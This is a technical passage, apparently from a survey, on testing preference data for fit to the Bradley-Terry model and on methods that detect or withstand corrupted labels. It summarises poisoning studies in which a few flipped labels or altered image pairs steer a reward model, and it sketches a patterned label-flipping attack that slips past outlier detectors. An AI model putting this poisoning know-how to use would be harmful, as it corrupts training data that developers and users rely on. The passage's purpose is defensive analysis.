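Even an entirely invented dataset can pass a test of whether the model fits. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that labels fit the Bradley-Terry model whenever the chosen and rejected answers are drawn independently from two separate sources. Suppose a forger, without comparing any answers, fills the "chosen" column by drawing A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and the "rejected" column by drawing them 10%, 30% and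 60% of the time. After the forger discards rows with the same answer in both columns, A beats B 86% of the time, B beats C 86% and A beats C 97%. The Bradley-Terry model gives the same rates for rewards of 3.6, 1.8 and 0.

Rejecting the model becomes less informative as the dataset grows, because honest people never follow a simple formula exactly and a large enough sample will expose even a trivial departure. For example, a dataset with 100 items and 10 comparisons per pair might reveal a deviation about a quarter the size of the 13-point difference between Frederick and colleagues' percentage and wheel gambles. An investigator should therefore look at how large the misfit is and which pairs it affects, as well as whether the test rejects the model.

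One way to judge the size of the misfit is to measure how much it harms predictions. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) fits the Bradley-Terry model to some comparisons, uses it to predict others, and then makes the same predictions from each pair's raw win rate. If the raw rates predict better, the model may be misspecified. Prediction error is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual label. With plenty of data, the error on the misfitting dataset would be 0.636 under the Bradley-Terry model and 0.609 with raw win rates. The paper also checks the total misfit, the largest residual on any pair relative to chance, and the size of the cyclic remainder.

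These checks gave fewer warnings after the paper's method had discarded some comparisons. A good fit is therefore weaker evidence for the assumed model if someone has already filtered the data, as Wang and colleagues did. An investigator should test the original labels if they are still available.

### When each pair has only one label

Most language-model datasets compare each pair of answers once, and neither answer appears in any other comparison. The Makur and Singh statistic leaves out every such pair. Collecting more labels on the same pairs wouldn't make it possible to test the Bradley-Terry model, because the model can match any choice rate on an isolated pair with the right reward gap. It can fail to fit only where comparisons form loops, so a thousand prompts with two answers each provide no checks on it. Comparing all 45 pairs among ten answers provides 36 independent checks.

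Some datasets compare every pair within a small set of answers, but only once each. In these datasets, the number of triples of answers that form a cycle, a statistic that Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith introduced, adds no evidence for or against a Bradley-Terry model once we know how many comparisons each answer won and lost. The formula for the number of cycles, which Jiang and colleagues give, depends only on those totals, and a Bradley-Terry fit reproduces them exactly (unless some answers won or lost every comparison against the rest, in which case it can only approach them). The number of cycles mostly reflects how close the answers are in reward and how consistently people choose.

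Grouping the answers is more useful. If the file records which language model wrote each answer, the investigator can treat the language models as the items being compared, as Makur and Singh did with the chatbot votes. Thousands of answer pairs with one label each then become a few pairs of models with many labels each. The investigator can also group answers by other features, such as whether they are short, medium or long.

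Pooling labels from different kinds of prompt can create a misfit, though. Suppose annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly on three equally common kinds of prompt. On coding prompts, language models A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. On writing prompts, B has 2, C has 1 and A has 0. On maths prompts, C has 2, A has 1 and B has 0. In the pooled labels, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 53% of the time. An investigator should repeat the test within each kind of prompt before blaming the annotators.

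*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) lets the preference between two language models vary with the prompt. It uses machine learning to estimate the choice probabilities for each prompt, and one of its ranking methods then finds the scores whose differences come closest to the resulting log-odds. This is the same calculation as the score part of the Hodge decomposition, so the part of the log-odds that the scores don't fit is the cyclic remainder for that prompt. An investigator could examine that remainder, but it would contain the machine-learning model's errors as well as the annotators' departures from Bradley-Terry.

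A reward model can also link isolated pairs, because it predicts rewards from features of the answers' text. The investigator can train one on part of the data, collect the remaining pairs with a predicted gap of about 3, and check whether 95% of the labels favour the answer with the higher predicted reward. With 1,000 such pairs, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points, so a rate of 86% would be a clear failure.

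To find out what is causing a failure, the investigator can add a feature to the model and see whether the fit improves. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) compares models this way, with home advantage as its motivating example. For preference labels, the equivalent feature is which answer appeared first. Frauen and colleagues include a term for this order in their version of the Bradley-Terry formula.

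Only some features can explain cycles. If each extra hundred words adds a fixed amount to an answer's appeal, length only changes each answer's score, and score differences always sum to zero around a loop. A feature of the pair, such as whether two answers differ in length by more than some noticeable amount, can leave a remainder. Okahara and colleagues build a model that estimates how much of the cyclic remainder such pair features explain and how much they leave unexplained.

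Pukdee and colleagues suggest testing whether the chosen and rejected answers are independent of each other given the prompt. They regard editing rejected answers to produce the chosen ones as a warning sign. Such tests are hard to run on long texts, and their results are easy to misread because independence is sufficient but not necessary for a Bradley-Terry fit. For example, if annotators who follow the model perfectly label randomly drawn pairs, the chosen and rejected answers are generally not independent.

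Every test that relies on features also tests the reward model. A rate of 86% instead of 95% could come from flipped labels, careless annotators, or a network that overestimated the gaps. The investigator can check for the last of these by training a different network on the same labels. If the shortfall disappears, the first network probably caused it. If it remains, the cause may still be something that both networks miss.

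## Treating the misfit as bad labels or as richer choice

When a dataset fails a fit test, the developer still has to train something on it, and there are two kinds of method for doing so. Outlier methods keep the Bradley-Terry model and assume that some labels are wrong. Richer choice models keep all the labels and assume that people choose by a more complicated rule. Both kinds can fit the dataset perfectly, so the quality of the fit doesn't show which assumption is right.

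### An offset for every label

R3M, an outlier method that Bukharin and colleagues published in 2024, adds one number to the Bradley-Terry formula for each label:

P(recorded choice) = sigma(reward of chosen output − reward of rejected output + offset)

An ordinary label has an offset of zero. A large offset lets the model fit a surprising label without changing the rewards. Without a penalty on offsets, the model could fit every label this way and learn nothing about the outputs, so R3M adds a penalty of lambda times the offset, where lambda is between 0 and 1.

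For each label, R3M works out the margin, which is the current reward of the chosen output minus that of the rejected one. It then asks whether an offset is worth its cost. A small increase in the offset reduces the label's prediction error by that increase times the probability the model gave to the opposite choice. This exceeds the penalty as long as the model gives the recorded choice a probability below 1 − lambda. The best offset is therefore

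offset = max(log(1/lambda − 1) − margin, 0)

R3M flags a label by giving it a positive offset when the label's margin is below log(1/lambda − 1). It then updates the rewards with the offsets in place and repeats the process. At lambda = 0.75, the threshold is −1.10, so R3M flags any label that the model assigned a probability below 25%.

R3M caps the weight of any one label in the update at lambda. A flagged label still counts, with a weight of exactly lambda. When lambda is 0.75, for example, the weight of a label at a margin of −3 falls from 0.95 to 0.75.

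### Honest choices below the threshold

Suppose two outputs have a reward gap of 2 and annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. They choose the worse output 12% of the time, and each of those labels has a margin of −2. Bukharin and colleagues tried lambda values from 0.65 to 0.85 on text, which put R3M's flagging threshold between −0.62 and −1.73. R3M would flag all of these honest labels at every setting in that range. At lambda = 0.75, limiting the weight of these labels also raises the fitted gap from 2 to 2.18.

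When lambda is 0.75, the rule flags no labels on a pair with a gap of 1, although 27% of honest labels on such pairs favour the worse output. The number of flags therefore depends on how many pairs have large gaps as well as on how many labels are wrong.

This matters for the two figures that Bukharin and colleagues report from real data. R3M flagged 1.2% of the labels in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogue dataset and 10.8% in a dataset of Reddit post summaries. They conclude that both contain noisy preferences and that the summaries may contain more. But honest Bradley-Terry annotators would produce a rate of 1.2% if one pair in ten had a gap of 2 and the rest had gaps too small to trigger a flag, and 10.7% if nine pairs in ten had a gap of 2. The figures also depend on lambda, which the team tuned separately for each dataset, so even the comparison between them is shaky.

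An investigator could learn something from the flags by comparing how many there are with how many the model predicts. This amounts to the earlier check on pairs with a predicted gap of about 3.

Limiting the weight of flagged labels seemed to help. Claude 3 Sonnet judged the trained models' answers against the starting model's on 800 prompts. The win rate was 64.1% on dialogue and 62.1% on summaries with R3M, compared with 59.9% and 57.7% with ordinary DPO. This gain could occur without any false labels, because a training method that fits honest random errors less closely can also give better results.

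Claude also agreed with flagged labels less often than with unflagged ones. This is weak evidence of corruption, because most judges would also disagree with an honest minority choice.

### What the simulated noise contained

Bukharin and colleagues tested R3M on simulated robots with three kinds of "noise". Two were honest errors already described, Boltzmann randomness and short-sighted judgment. The third, the only one that resembled an attack, reversed the labels on the pairs with the largest true reward gaps, usually 4, 8 or 16 pairs in each batch of 64.

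R3M flagged surprising labels in all three cases and usually improved the result. With short-sighted judges, one robot's performance rose from 69% to 79% of what training on the true reward achieved. When a quarter of the labels were reversed on the easiest pairs, the same robot's performance collapsed with or without R3M, to 21% and 9%. R3M is useful for building a more robust reward model, but its flags don't distinguish between chance, bias and sabotage.

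In 15 of the 27 robot settings, the best lambda was below 0.5, which makes the threshold positive. At lambda = 0.1, the lowest value used, R3M flags every label unless the model gives it at least a 90% chance, so the model could agree with most of the flagged labels. The improved performance in those runs did not come from identifying false labels.

The paper's theorem does not fill this gap. It shows that the error in the rewards shrinks to zero if the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the dataset. But the theorem uses a penalty so high that the best offset for every label is zero, which in the formula above means that lambda is 1 and the threshold is minus infinity. The theorem therefore shows that ordinary Bradley-Terry fitting can tolerate a few corrupted labels, but it doesn't show that R3M can find which labels are corrupted.

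Bukharin and colleagues say R3M can also be useful on clean data. If the true reward changes abruptly in some region, a network may fit that region badly, and R3M can treat the labels there as outliers so that they don't distort the fit elsewhere. But those labels are correct, so treating them as outliers loses accurate information about that region.

### Surprising results that were true

Statisticians had used the same idea on rankings a decade earlier. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Statistical Ranking*, gave each comparison its own penalised offset and showed that the method looks for outliers only in the part of the data that no set of scores can reproduce, which is the cyclic remainder in the Hodge decomposition. It searches for a few comparisons that would account for that remainder. False labels that only shift the scores, as in the well-fitting dataset, leave no distinctive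 trace in it.

In simulations with 16 items, the team reversed a random share of the comparisons and used the method to rank all of them by suspicion. With 1,000 comparisons, a reversed one ranked as more suspicious than a genuine one 99.9% of the time when 5% were reversed, 90% of the time when 40% were, and half the time, no better than chance, when 50% were. The setup made the task easier because every unreversed comparison followed the true order exactly, so there were no honest errors to confuse with the false ones.

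On real data, the method flagged surprising results whose winners had been recorded correctly. Among the 1,230 games of the NBA's 2010–11 season, the thirteen it ranked as most suspect included the Milwaukee Bucks' 98–79 win over the much stronger Los Angeles Lakers. Among 4,074 tennis matches, its top eight were all wins by lower-ranked players, including Nikolay Davydenko's over Rafael Nadal.

In the most instructive case, eleven people compared two damaged photographs online, one blurred and the other with blocky patches in the background. Seven preferred the blocky one. After removing the 5% of comparisons that looked most suspicious, the method ranked the blurred one higher. Xu and colleagues then asked 20 more people in a laboratory, and 80% preferred the blurred photograph. The method had correctly predicted the wider opinion, but the team explained the disagreement without bad labels,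 saying that people who look at the foreground mind the blur while people who look at the whole picture mind the blocks.

A later paper in the same line of work, *Exploring Outliers in Crowdsourced Ranking for QoE* (2017), lists unusual test conditions and odd content alongside human error as causes of outliers. The guarantees for its faster methods cover only a limited number of outliers. For ten items with one comparison per pair, the guarantee for one of these methods covers one outlier among the 45 comparisons but not two, although the method may still work with two.

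### Correcting for a flip rate

Other outlier methods assume that each label was flipped with some probability and correct the training for it, without trying to single out labels. In rDPO (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024), the developer supplies one flip rate for the whole dataset. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces FA-DPO, which estimates a separate flip probability for each pair, and compares the two methods' effects on each label.

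The table shows the weight of one label on a pair with a gap of 3. Lambda is 0.75 for R3M, and the flip rate is 10% for the other two methods.

| Method | Label favours the better output | Label favours the worse output |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| R3M | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| rDPO | 0.17 | 1.08 |
| FA-DPO | 0.04 | 0.26 |

With 10% of labels flipped at random, rDPO adds 0.125 to the weight of every label, including those that are probably false. Far more labels favor the better output, so the added weight widens the gap between the outputs overall. The better output wins only 86% of the recorded labels, and rDPO restores the fitted rate to 95%. It does the same subtraction and division that Suh and colleagues use, but during training. FA-DPO reaches the same rate by giving less weight to surprising labels.

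Both corrections depend on the assumed flip rate being accurate. If no labels were flipped but the developer sets the rate at 10%, rDPO inflates a true gap of 2 to 3.7.

FA-DPO estimates its flip probabilities from the lengths of the two answers, how predictable their wording is to the language model, and the current reward margin. This is more realistic than using a single rate, since people probably make more mistakes on long or difficult texts. But the method assumes that people's real intentions follow the Bradley-Terry model and that any departures come from distraction or tampering, so it cannot show that this assumption is wrong.

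The misfitting dataset shows how this could go wrong. If A is much longer than C, a model like FA-DPO can fit all three rates exactly by treating 34% of labels as flipped on pairs with a large difference in length. Its estimate of how often people prefer A to C would then be 88%, rather than the observed 62%. If the annotators dislike long answers, the model would be removing one of their preferences as if it were label error.

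### Limiting damage without finding culprits

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, study simple language-model policies that score each answer from a fixed list of numerical features. In such a policy, flipping a label changes the update by an amount that depends only on how far apart the two answers' features are. The developer can therefore calculate before training how much damage a flip on each pair could do, without determining which labels are false.

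Their Trim-K method removes the K pairs that could do the most damage, where K is the largest number of flips the developer thinks possible. A variant, Soft-Trim-K, keeps those pairs but gives them less weight. Swapping the winner and loser doesn't change a pair's score, so Trim-K would remove the same pairs whether or not any labels had been flipped, and its choice of pairs is not evidence that anyone corrupted them.

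In return, it guarantees a limit on how far any set of up to K flips can move the update from the one that clean labels would give. This limit has two parts, the loss from discarding good data and the damage that flips could still do on the remaining pairs. If K is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the developer discards more good labels than necessary.

Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of 160,000 labels, which they describe as a severe stress test, and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting policy and one trained on clean labels (zero means identical). When the flips fell on the highest-impact pairs, Trim-K cut the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. This was the ideal case for Trim-K, which removes the same kind of pair that the attack targets. For an attack designed to steer the policy towards a chosen target, they added a penalty for moving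 far from the starting policy. The divergence was 0.130 with the penalty alone and 0.118 with trimming as well. At lower rates of flipping, losing the trimmed data sometimes did more harm than the attack.

An investigator should keep a copy of the pairs Trim-K removes. In these policies, two answers can have a large reward gap only if their features differ a lot, so the removed pairs are likely to include many of the easy ones, which are the most useful for distinguishing random flips from a lower beta.

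### Keeping the labels and enlarging the model

Richer choice models start from the opposite premise, that the labels record what people really prefer. The General Preference Model, which Huang and colleagues describe and extend, gives each answer a list of numbers instead of a single reward. In the simplest version, each answer has two numbers, x and y, and

log-odds of A over B = x_A × y_B − y_A × x_B

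If every answer's second number is 1, the log-odds are just the difference between the first numbers, so the Bradley-Terry model is a special case. But suppose the two numbers place A, B and C at equal distances around a circle of radius 1. The log-odds are 0.87 for A over B, for B over C and for C over A, so each beats the next 70% of the time, which no set of rewards could produce.

The circle cannot represent three answers that form a cycle and a fourth that beats them all, even if everyone thinks the fourth is the best. Each answer beats only those within the next half-turn, and three answers that form a cycle are spread around the whole circle, so at least one of them is always outside the half that the fourth answer beats. Huang and colleagues prove that with more numbers per answer the model can represent some cycles with a clear winner above them, but that however many numbers each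 answer gets, there is a cycle for which the model fails.

Their solution, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, adds an ordinary reward gap to the circular part. It can fit the misfitting dataset exactly, with the same scores and cyclic remainder as the Hodge decomposition. If an adversary had produced that dataset by reversing A–C labels, the model would fit it just as well and represent the corruption as part of human preference.

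On RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models, the hybrid model improved on both the Bradley-Terry and General Preference models, by 1.23% with the small base model Gemma-2B-it. The gain was largest on questions with several equally good answers. This suggests that the extra flexibility reflects a real pattern in people's preferences, but not that those preferences are cyclic, since a tie between answers is not a cycle.

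### Training without a best answer

When preferences are cyclic, no answer beats all the others, so it isn't obvious what to train a system to produce. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats training as a game between two language models. Each produces an answer, and the model whose answer people prefer wins. The method looks for a model that no rival can beat more than half the time.

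For example, suppose people choose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 60% and C over A 60%. A Bradley-Terry fit puts A first because of its large win over B. But a system that always produced A would lose to one that always produced C. The game's solution produces A and B a sixth of the time each and C two thirds of the time, and it wins half its comparisons against any rival.

This assumes that every recorded rate reflects what annotators really prefer. Suppose honest annotators prefer A to C 55% of the time, and an adversary switches 15% of all the A–C labels from A to C. With the honest labels, A beats both rivals, so the solution always produces A. With the corrupted labels, it produces A only one time in six, although the Bradley-Terry fit still ranks A first.

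Okahara and colleagues take a more cautious approach, with a Bayesian model that adds a cyclic part to the Bradley-Terry rewards but uses a prior that keeps most of this part close to zero. Strong evidence can override the prior in particular places without loosening it everywhere. The model also gives the probability that the data meet each of the three standards of stochastic transitivity, so an investigator can see how likely it is that any ranking exists. They tested it on simulated data and on records of dominance among animals, not on preference labels.

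Okahara's model is surprisingly similar to R3M, an outlier method. Both start from Bradley-Terry log-odds and add corrections that are assumed to be mostly zero. R3M treats a large correction as a bad label, while Okahara's model treats it as an intransitive preference.

### The assumption that separates them

A method that attributes some of the misfit to corruption and the rest to honest human choices has to assume that the two look different in the data. Methods usually assume that corruption is rare and has no pattern, while honest departures from Bradley-Terry are widespread and follow a few patterns.

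*CURATRON* puts the log-odds for every pair of answers into a square table, with a row and a column for each answer. It then splits the table into a low-rank part and a sparse part, which has few nonzero entries. A table's rank is the number of independent patterns needed to build it. A Bradley-Terry table has rank 2 because each entry is the row's reward minus the column's reward. *CURATRON* treats a table close to rank 2 as clean and a higher rank as a sign of noise or corruption.

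But adding one circle of cyclic preferences to a set of rewards typically gives a table of rank 4. Huang and colleagues would count the extra patterns as human preferences. *CURATRON* would treat them as damage if set to rank 2 and accept them if set to rank 4, so whoever chooses the rank decides in advance which departures count as honest.

The rank test also needs more than three answers. Any table of log-odds for three answers has rank at most 2, so the misfitting dataset passes even though it violates the Bradley-Terry model.

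Even separating a simple pattern from sparse corruption requires extra assumptions. If an adversary changes the log-odds for just one pair, the change is sparse, but it is also simple, with rank 2. *CURATRON* therefore assumes that the honest pattern is spread fairly evenly across the answers. Its guarantee for Bradley-Terry data also requires that the adversary corrupt fewer than one in 1,024 of the pairs involving any one answer, even in the most favourable case. This means it covers no corruption at all unless a prompt has over a thousand answers.

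In practice, the method can cope with far more. In simulations with 500 answers, it recovered the ranking well when about a fifth of the pairs were corrupted. But the simulation chose those pairs at random and shifted their log-odds by 5 to 10 in a random direction. A shift of 5 turns an even split into 99.3% to 0.7%. An adversary trying to avoid notice would be unlikely to corrupt labels this way.

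### A patterned attack

Suppose ten answers are equally good and two of them recommend a certain product. Honest annotators split evenly on every pair. An adversary reverses enough labels that each of the two answers wins 73% of the time against each of the other eight. This requires reversing 8.2% of all the labels, all of them in 16 of the 45 pairs.

The result fits the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, with an extra reward of 1 for recommending the product. The table still has rank 2, so *CURATRON* puts nothing in the sparse part. There are also no cycles for a richer choice model to explain.

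R3M misses the attack and increases its effect. At lambda = 0.65, it flags the 27% of labels on those 16 pairs that still favour an answer without the product. These labels make up 9.6% of the dataset, and all of them are honest, because the adversary only reversed labels in the other direction. By limiting their weight, R3M raises the product's advantage from 1 to 1.16. Trim-K's guarantee still holds if K is large enough, even if the attack has a pattern, but it can't show that an attack took place.

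Adversaries with a specific goal probably corrupt labels in a pattern, because a reward model generalizes to new outputs only through features they share with the outputs it was trained on. Reversing unrelated labels adds noise but cannot easily steer the model. To make it recommend a product, for example, an adversary has to tie the false labels to that product. The assumption that corruption has no pattern therefore fits vandalism and faulty software better than it fits deliberate steering.

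### A rare honest quirk

The other half of the assumption can fail too. Suppose two of the ten answers are identical except that one contains a spelling mistake. The mistake hardly matters when either answer is compared with the other eight, so the two answers' rewards differ by only 0.2. That difference predicts that people will choose the correct version 55% of the time. But when people compare the two answers directly, the mistake is the only difference, and 85% choose the correct version.

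If the other 44 pairs fit the Bradley-Terry model, this looks just like a small, targeted attack. An adversary could have produced it by reversing 30% of the labels on that pair, or 0.7% of all labels. A method that looks for sparse exceptions would correctly flag the pair as an exception, but someone would have to read the two answers to see the innocent reason.

It is hard to say how often such quirks occur, but the honest departures in earlier sections were mostly widespread. Position, length, wording and small trade-offs between attributes affect many pairs in the same way. The assumption therefore holds more reliably for honest annotators than for adversaries. If an outlier method flags a few scattered, unrelated pairs, they are worth reading, but if it flags nothing, or flags labels that share an obvious feature, the result is little evidence about whether anyone tampered with the labels.

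All these methods also look for rare labels or pairs, without grouping the labels by annotator. If a few annotators falsified all their labels, those labels might be spread thinly over thousands of pairs and follow a clear pattern, but the annotators themselves would still be rare.

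## Evidence from attacks and from annotators' records

Several research teams have falsified labels in their own copies of preference datasets to measure the damage. Because they know which labels are false, they can also measure how many a defender would catch.

### How few false labels it takes

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, flipped a small share of labels to raise the reward of one chosen output, the target. They then measured how often the trained reward model scored the target above other outputs:

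| Data | Labels flipped | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of language-model answers | 0.3% | 100% |
| Product recommendations | 1% | 60–70% |
| Product recommendations | 5% | 100% |
| Atari games | 5% | nearly 50% |
| Simulated robot, most vulnerable of three | 10% | about 90% |
| Simulated robots, other two | 10% | just over 50% |

They also tested how corrupting a reward model affects a language model trained with it. Without an attack, the language model gave the target response less than 1% of the time. With 1% of labels flipped, it did so 93% of the time, and with 5% flipped, 99%. The language data were especially easy to corrupt because they contained many near-identical responses, so a few labels strongly affected the reward model's scores for all of them.

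The attacked reward models stayed almost as accurate on ordinary test pairs, so a defender who checked only that accuracy would probably have missed the attacks. Wu and colleagues tried several defences, including one that discards the labels with the largest prediction errors, but none had much effect on the language data. The best results came from product recommendations with 10% of labels flipped, where a method that limits the influence of any single label cut the attack's success rate from 100% to about 60%. Discarding labels with large errors probably failed for the same reason that R3M missed the product-promoting attack described earlier. When false labels share a pattern, the model learns the pattern, and its prediction errors on those labels become small.

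Wu and colleagues note that 70 annotators supplied one publicly available safety dataset of about 330,000 pairs, so four of them could corrupt nearly 6% of it. One annotator would supply 1.4% on average, more than four times the share that was enough in the experiment. But an annotator can falsify labels only for the pairs the developer assigns, whereas Wu and colleagues could flip any label.

In a later paper, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) also examine when an attack is impossible. They study DPO on a fixed dataset, using the same simple policies as in their work on Trim-K. For these policies, one flip shifts the training gradient by at most twice the strength of the drift penalty, and an adversary needs a certain total shift to make training settle on a particular policy. If each flip shifts the gradient by at most 0.2 and the target policy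 requires a total shift of 3, the adversary needs at least 15 flips. An investigator who has independent grounds for expecting a certain honest policy can use the same bound to find the fewest flips that could explain the difference between that policy and the trained one, and compare that number with any limit inferred from the access logs.

Yang and colleagues also tested their methods on 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. Flipping seven labels left the trained policy about 19 times as far from the clean policy as from the target. However, they had built the target by first choosing seven flips, so the result doesn't show that seven flips could reach a policy an adversary wanted for its own sake.

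### Poisoned pairs with honest labels

An adversary can also corrupt a dataset without falsifying any label. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Illusion*, tested an attack called BadReward on systems that generate images from text. The adversary supplies subtly altered images, and annotators honestly prefer the one that the adversary wants them to choose. From these choices, the reward model learns to reward a feature of the preferred image that people can't see.

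Poisoning 2% of the preference pairs raised the share of one image generator's fruit pictures that included strawberries from 6% to 97%. Another of the six attack goals, getting the same generator to draw cats in an anime style, mostly failed.

Duan and colleagues tried to find the poisoned pairs with six statistical detectors. Two used the scores of a reward model trained on clean data and reached areas under the curve (AUCs) of 0.66 and 0.67. The AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random poisoned pair as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. At a threshold that flagged 5% of clean pairs, these two detectors caught 8.6% and 4.5% of the poisoned ones. The best of the other four, which looked for unusual image features, reached an AUC of 0.81 and caught 23.8%. Differences between the software that generated the clean and the poisoned images may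 explain some of that success. The remaining three were close to chance or worse.

Such detectors would help little in practice. In 10,000 pairs with 200 poisoned, a detector that catches 8.6% of the poisoned pairs would find 17 of them and also flag 490 clean pairs. People did no better when three annotators inspected each of 120 poisoned pairs for anything odd, as the group flagged only one pair. In a separate blind test, annotators preferred the adversary's chosen image in 92% of pairs, so relabelling would mostly confirm the original labels. An investigator worried about this kind of attack needs to know who supplied the outputs as well as who labelled them.

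### Error rates for each annotator

Grouping labels by annotator can reveal falsification that checking labels individually misses. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate how often each of several observers is wrong when nobody knows the right answers. Their method estimates a separate error rate for each observer and each possible right answer. For an annotator comparing A and B, the two rates are how often they record B when A is right and how often they record A when B is right.

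The method starts with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority vote on each pair. It estimates each annotator's error rates from those answers, then revises the answers by giving more weight to annotators who seem more accurate. It repeats both steps until the estimates change very little.

This can work because how often annotators agree depends on how accurate they are. Suppose three annotators label the same large set of pairs, make their errors independently, and each is as accurate when one answer is right as when the other is. Annotators 1 and 2 agree on 74% of pairs, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% would produce exactly these figures, but so would accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%, because two people who are usually wrong often choose the same wrong answer.

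Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Humans Help LLMs* that preference labels have no single right answer, because honest annotators may want different things. Checking annotators against an expert is therefore inefficient. On a pair where people choose A 73% of the time, a careful annotator and an expert drawn from the same population agree only 61% of the time, while someone who answers at random agrees with the expert 50% of the time. An investigator would need about 90 such checks for the difference to reach two standard errors.

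The Bradley-Terry version of Dawid and Skene's idea replaces the right answers with rewards and gives each annotator a single reliability, q, between 0 and 1:

P(annotator chooses A over B) = q × sigma(r_A − r_B) + (1 − q) × sigma(r_B − r_A)

With a reward gap of 1, an annotator with reliability q = 1 chooses the better output 73% of the time. This falls to 68% at q = 0.9, 50% at q = 0.5 and 27% at q = 0. A q near zero requires consistently opposing the usual preference. A saboteur would do that, but so would someone who honestly holds the opposite view or thinks the task is to pick the worse output. *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (2016) interprets a q near zero as a sign that the annotator is poorly informed or malicious, but someone who knows nothing would guess, which gives a q near 0.5.

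### Which group is faithful?

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each annotator a trust value that can be negative:

P(annotator chooses A over B) = sigma(trust × (r_A − r_B))

Each annotator has a separate beta, called trust, which is negative if the annotator tends to choose the output with the lower reward. The training method estimates trust and rewards together. It uses hostile annotators' labels by reversing them instead of discarding them.

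The formula contains only the product of trust and the reward gap, so reversing the sign of both leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Suppose A and B have rewards of 2 and 1, three annotators have a trust of 1, and a fourth has a trust of −1. The first three choose A 73% of the time and the fourth chooses it 27% of the time. These percentages stay the same if A and B have rewards of −2 and −1, the first three annotators have a trust of −1, and the fourth has a trust of 1. The same holds for any other pair of outputs, so the likelihood, which is the probability of the recorded labels under a given set of rewards and trust values, is also unchanged. In the version with q, replacing every q with 1 − q and reversing the sign of every reward has the same effect.

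This is Armstrong and Mindermann's reversal applied to many people at once. Knowing who gave each label shows which annotators oppose each other, but not which side is faithful. A common fix for sparse data doesn't show this either. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) describes a method that adds an imaginary item and a perfectly reliable imaginary annotator, who records one win and one loss for that item against every real item. This makes the estimates more stable, but because the wins and losses balance, the method still doesn't penalize reversing all the rewards.

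Hosseini and colleagues decide which annotators to trust by assuming that most are reliable. Their training starts with equal trust in everyone and equal rewards for all outputs, so the first update follows the larger group. The method learned the right direction in all 200 simulated runs with three reliable annotators and one adversary, but never with one reliable annotator and three adversaries. When training started from large random rewards instead, the method succeeded in only 36% of runs with a reliable majority, because the starting values often determined which group the method treated as reliable.

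An annotator who falsifies some labels and answers the rest honestly can also have a trust value like that of a careless annotator. In other simulations, an adversary reversed its preferences only a quarter or half of the time, and its estimated trust was near zero or slightly positive.

Suh and colleagues' model, which represents faithful and adversarial groups rather than individuals, has the same ambiguity. A population that is 30% faithful produces the same labels as one that is 70% faithful with all the preferences reversed. If the two groups are equally large, every label is a fair coin toss and contains no information. Their method also needs far more data when the size of the adversarial group is unknown. With 40% adversaries, it needs about 625 times as much data as with none, compared with 25 times as much when the share is known. Whether a better method could avoid this increase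 is an open question.

An investigator can replace the majority assumption with evidence about a few people. Suppose other evidence has established that one annotator is honest, and the rewards are known except for their sign. Ten of that annotator's labels on pairs whose rewards differ by 1 would typically favour the correct sign by about 100 to 1.

### When adversaries coordinate

Real adversaries don't have to simply reverse the truth. Computer scientists call participants Byzantine if they may behave in any way, including conspiring. Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine (2022), in *Byzantine Spectral Ranking*, assume that such voters know the true scores, the honest votes and the ranking algorithm. They prove that a standard method, which ranks items by how much time a random walker spends on each, can fail if any fixed share of voters, however small, is Byzantine. Collecting more votes doesn't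 remove the error.

Their own algorithm first has many voters compare one item with the same set of rivals. It looks for voters whose answers, taken together, lie unusually far from the median, and removes them when there are more of them than chance would produce. The remaining votes give a reliable ranking as long as honest voters outnumber Byzantine ones.

No algorithm can guarantee the right scores when half or more of the voters are Byzantine. If half the voters follow one set of scores and half follow another, the votes are the same whichever half is honest, so no algorithm can determine from them which scores are right.

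The guarantee also requires far more labels than preference datasets usually contain. If each item is compared with 50 others, the theorem needs at least 1,400 voters on every pair when 10% are Byzantine, and 22,500 when 40% are. The algorithm may keep Byzantine voters who do little harm, since removing them could also discard useful votes. It assumes that all honest voters share the same scores, so it could just as easily remove those with unusual tastes.

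### Judging people by an easy comparison

Another way to assess annotators is to see how often they prefer a strong language model to a weak one. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose this for chatbot users who occasionally choose between two responses. If attentive users prefer the stronger model with probability mu, then

P(user chooses the stronger model) = 0.5 + attentiveness × (mu − 0.5)

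Attentiveness runs from 0, for someone who clicks at random, to 1. When mu is 0.98, a user with an attentiveness of 0.98 chooses the stronger model 97% of the time, and one with an attentiveness of 0.2 chooses it 60% of the time. Fifty labels are plenty to tell these two users apart. When mu is 0.74, they choose it 74% and 55% of the time, and some users will be hard to classify. If the models are equally good, everyone chooses each one half the time, so the method cannot work.

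The labels also can't show whether the users are careless or the models are similar. Users would choose the stronger model 60% of the time if they were fully attentive and mu were 0.6, or if their attentiveness were 0.2 and mu were 1. Cai and Li suggest estimating mu separately by having experts label a few dozen examples.

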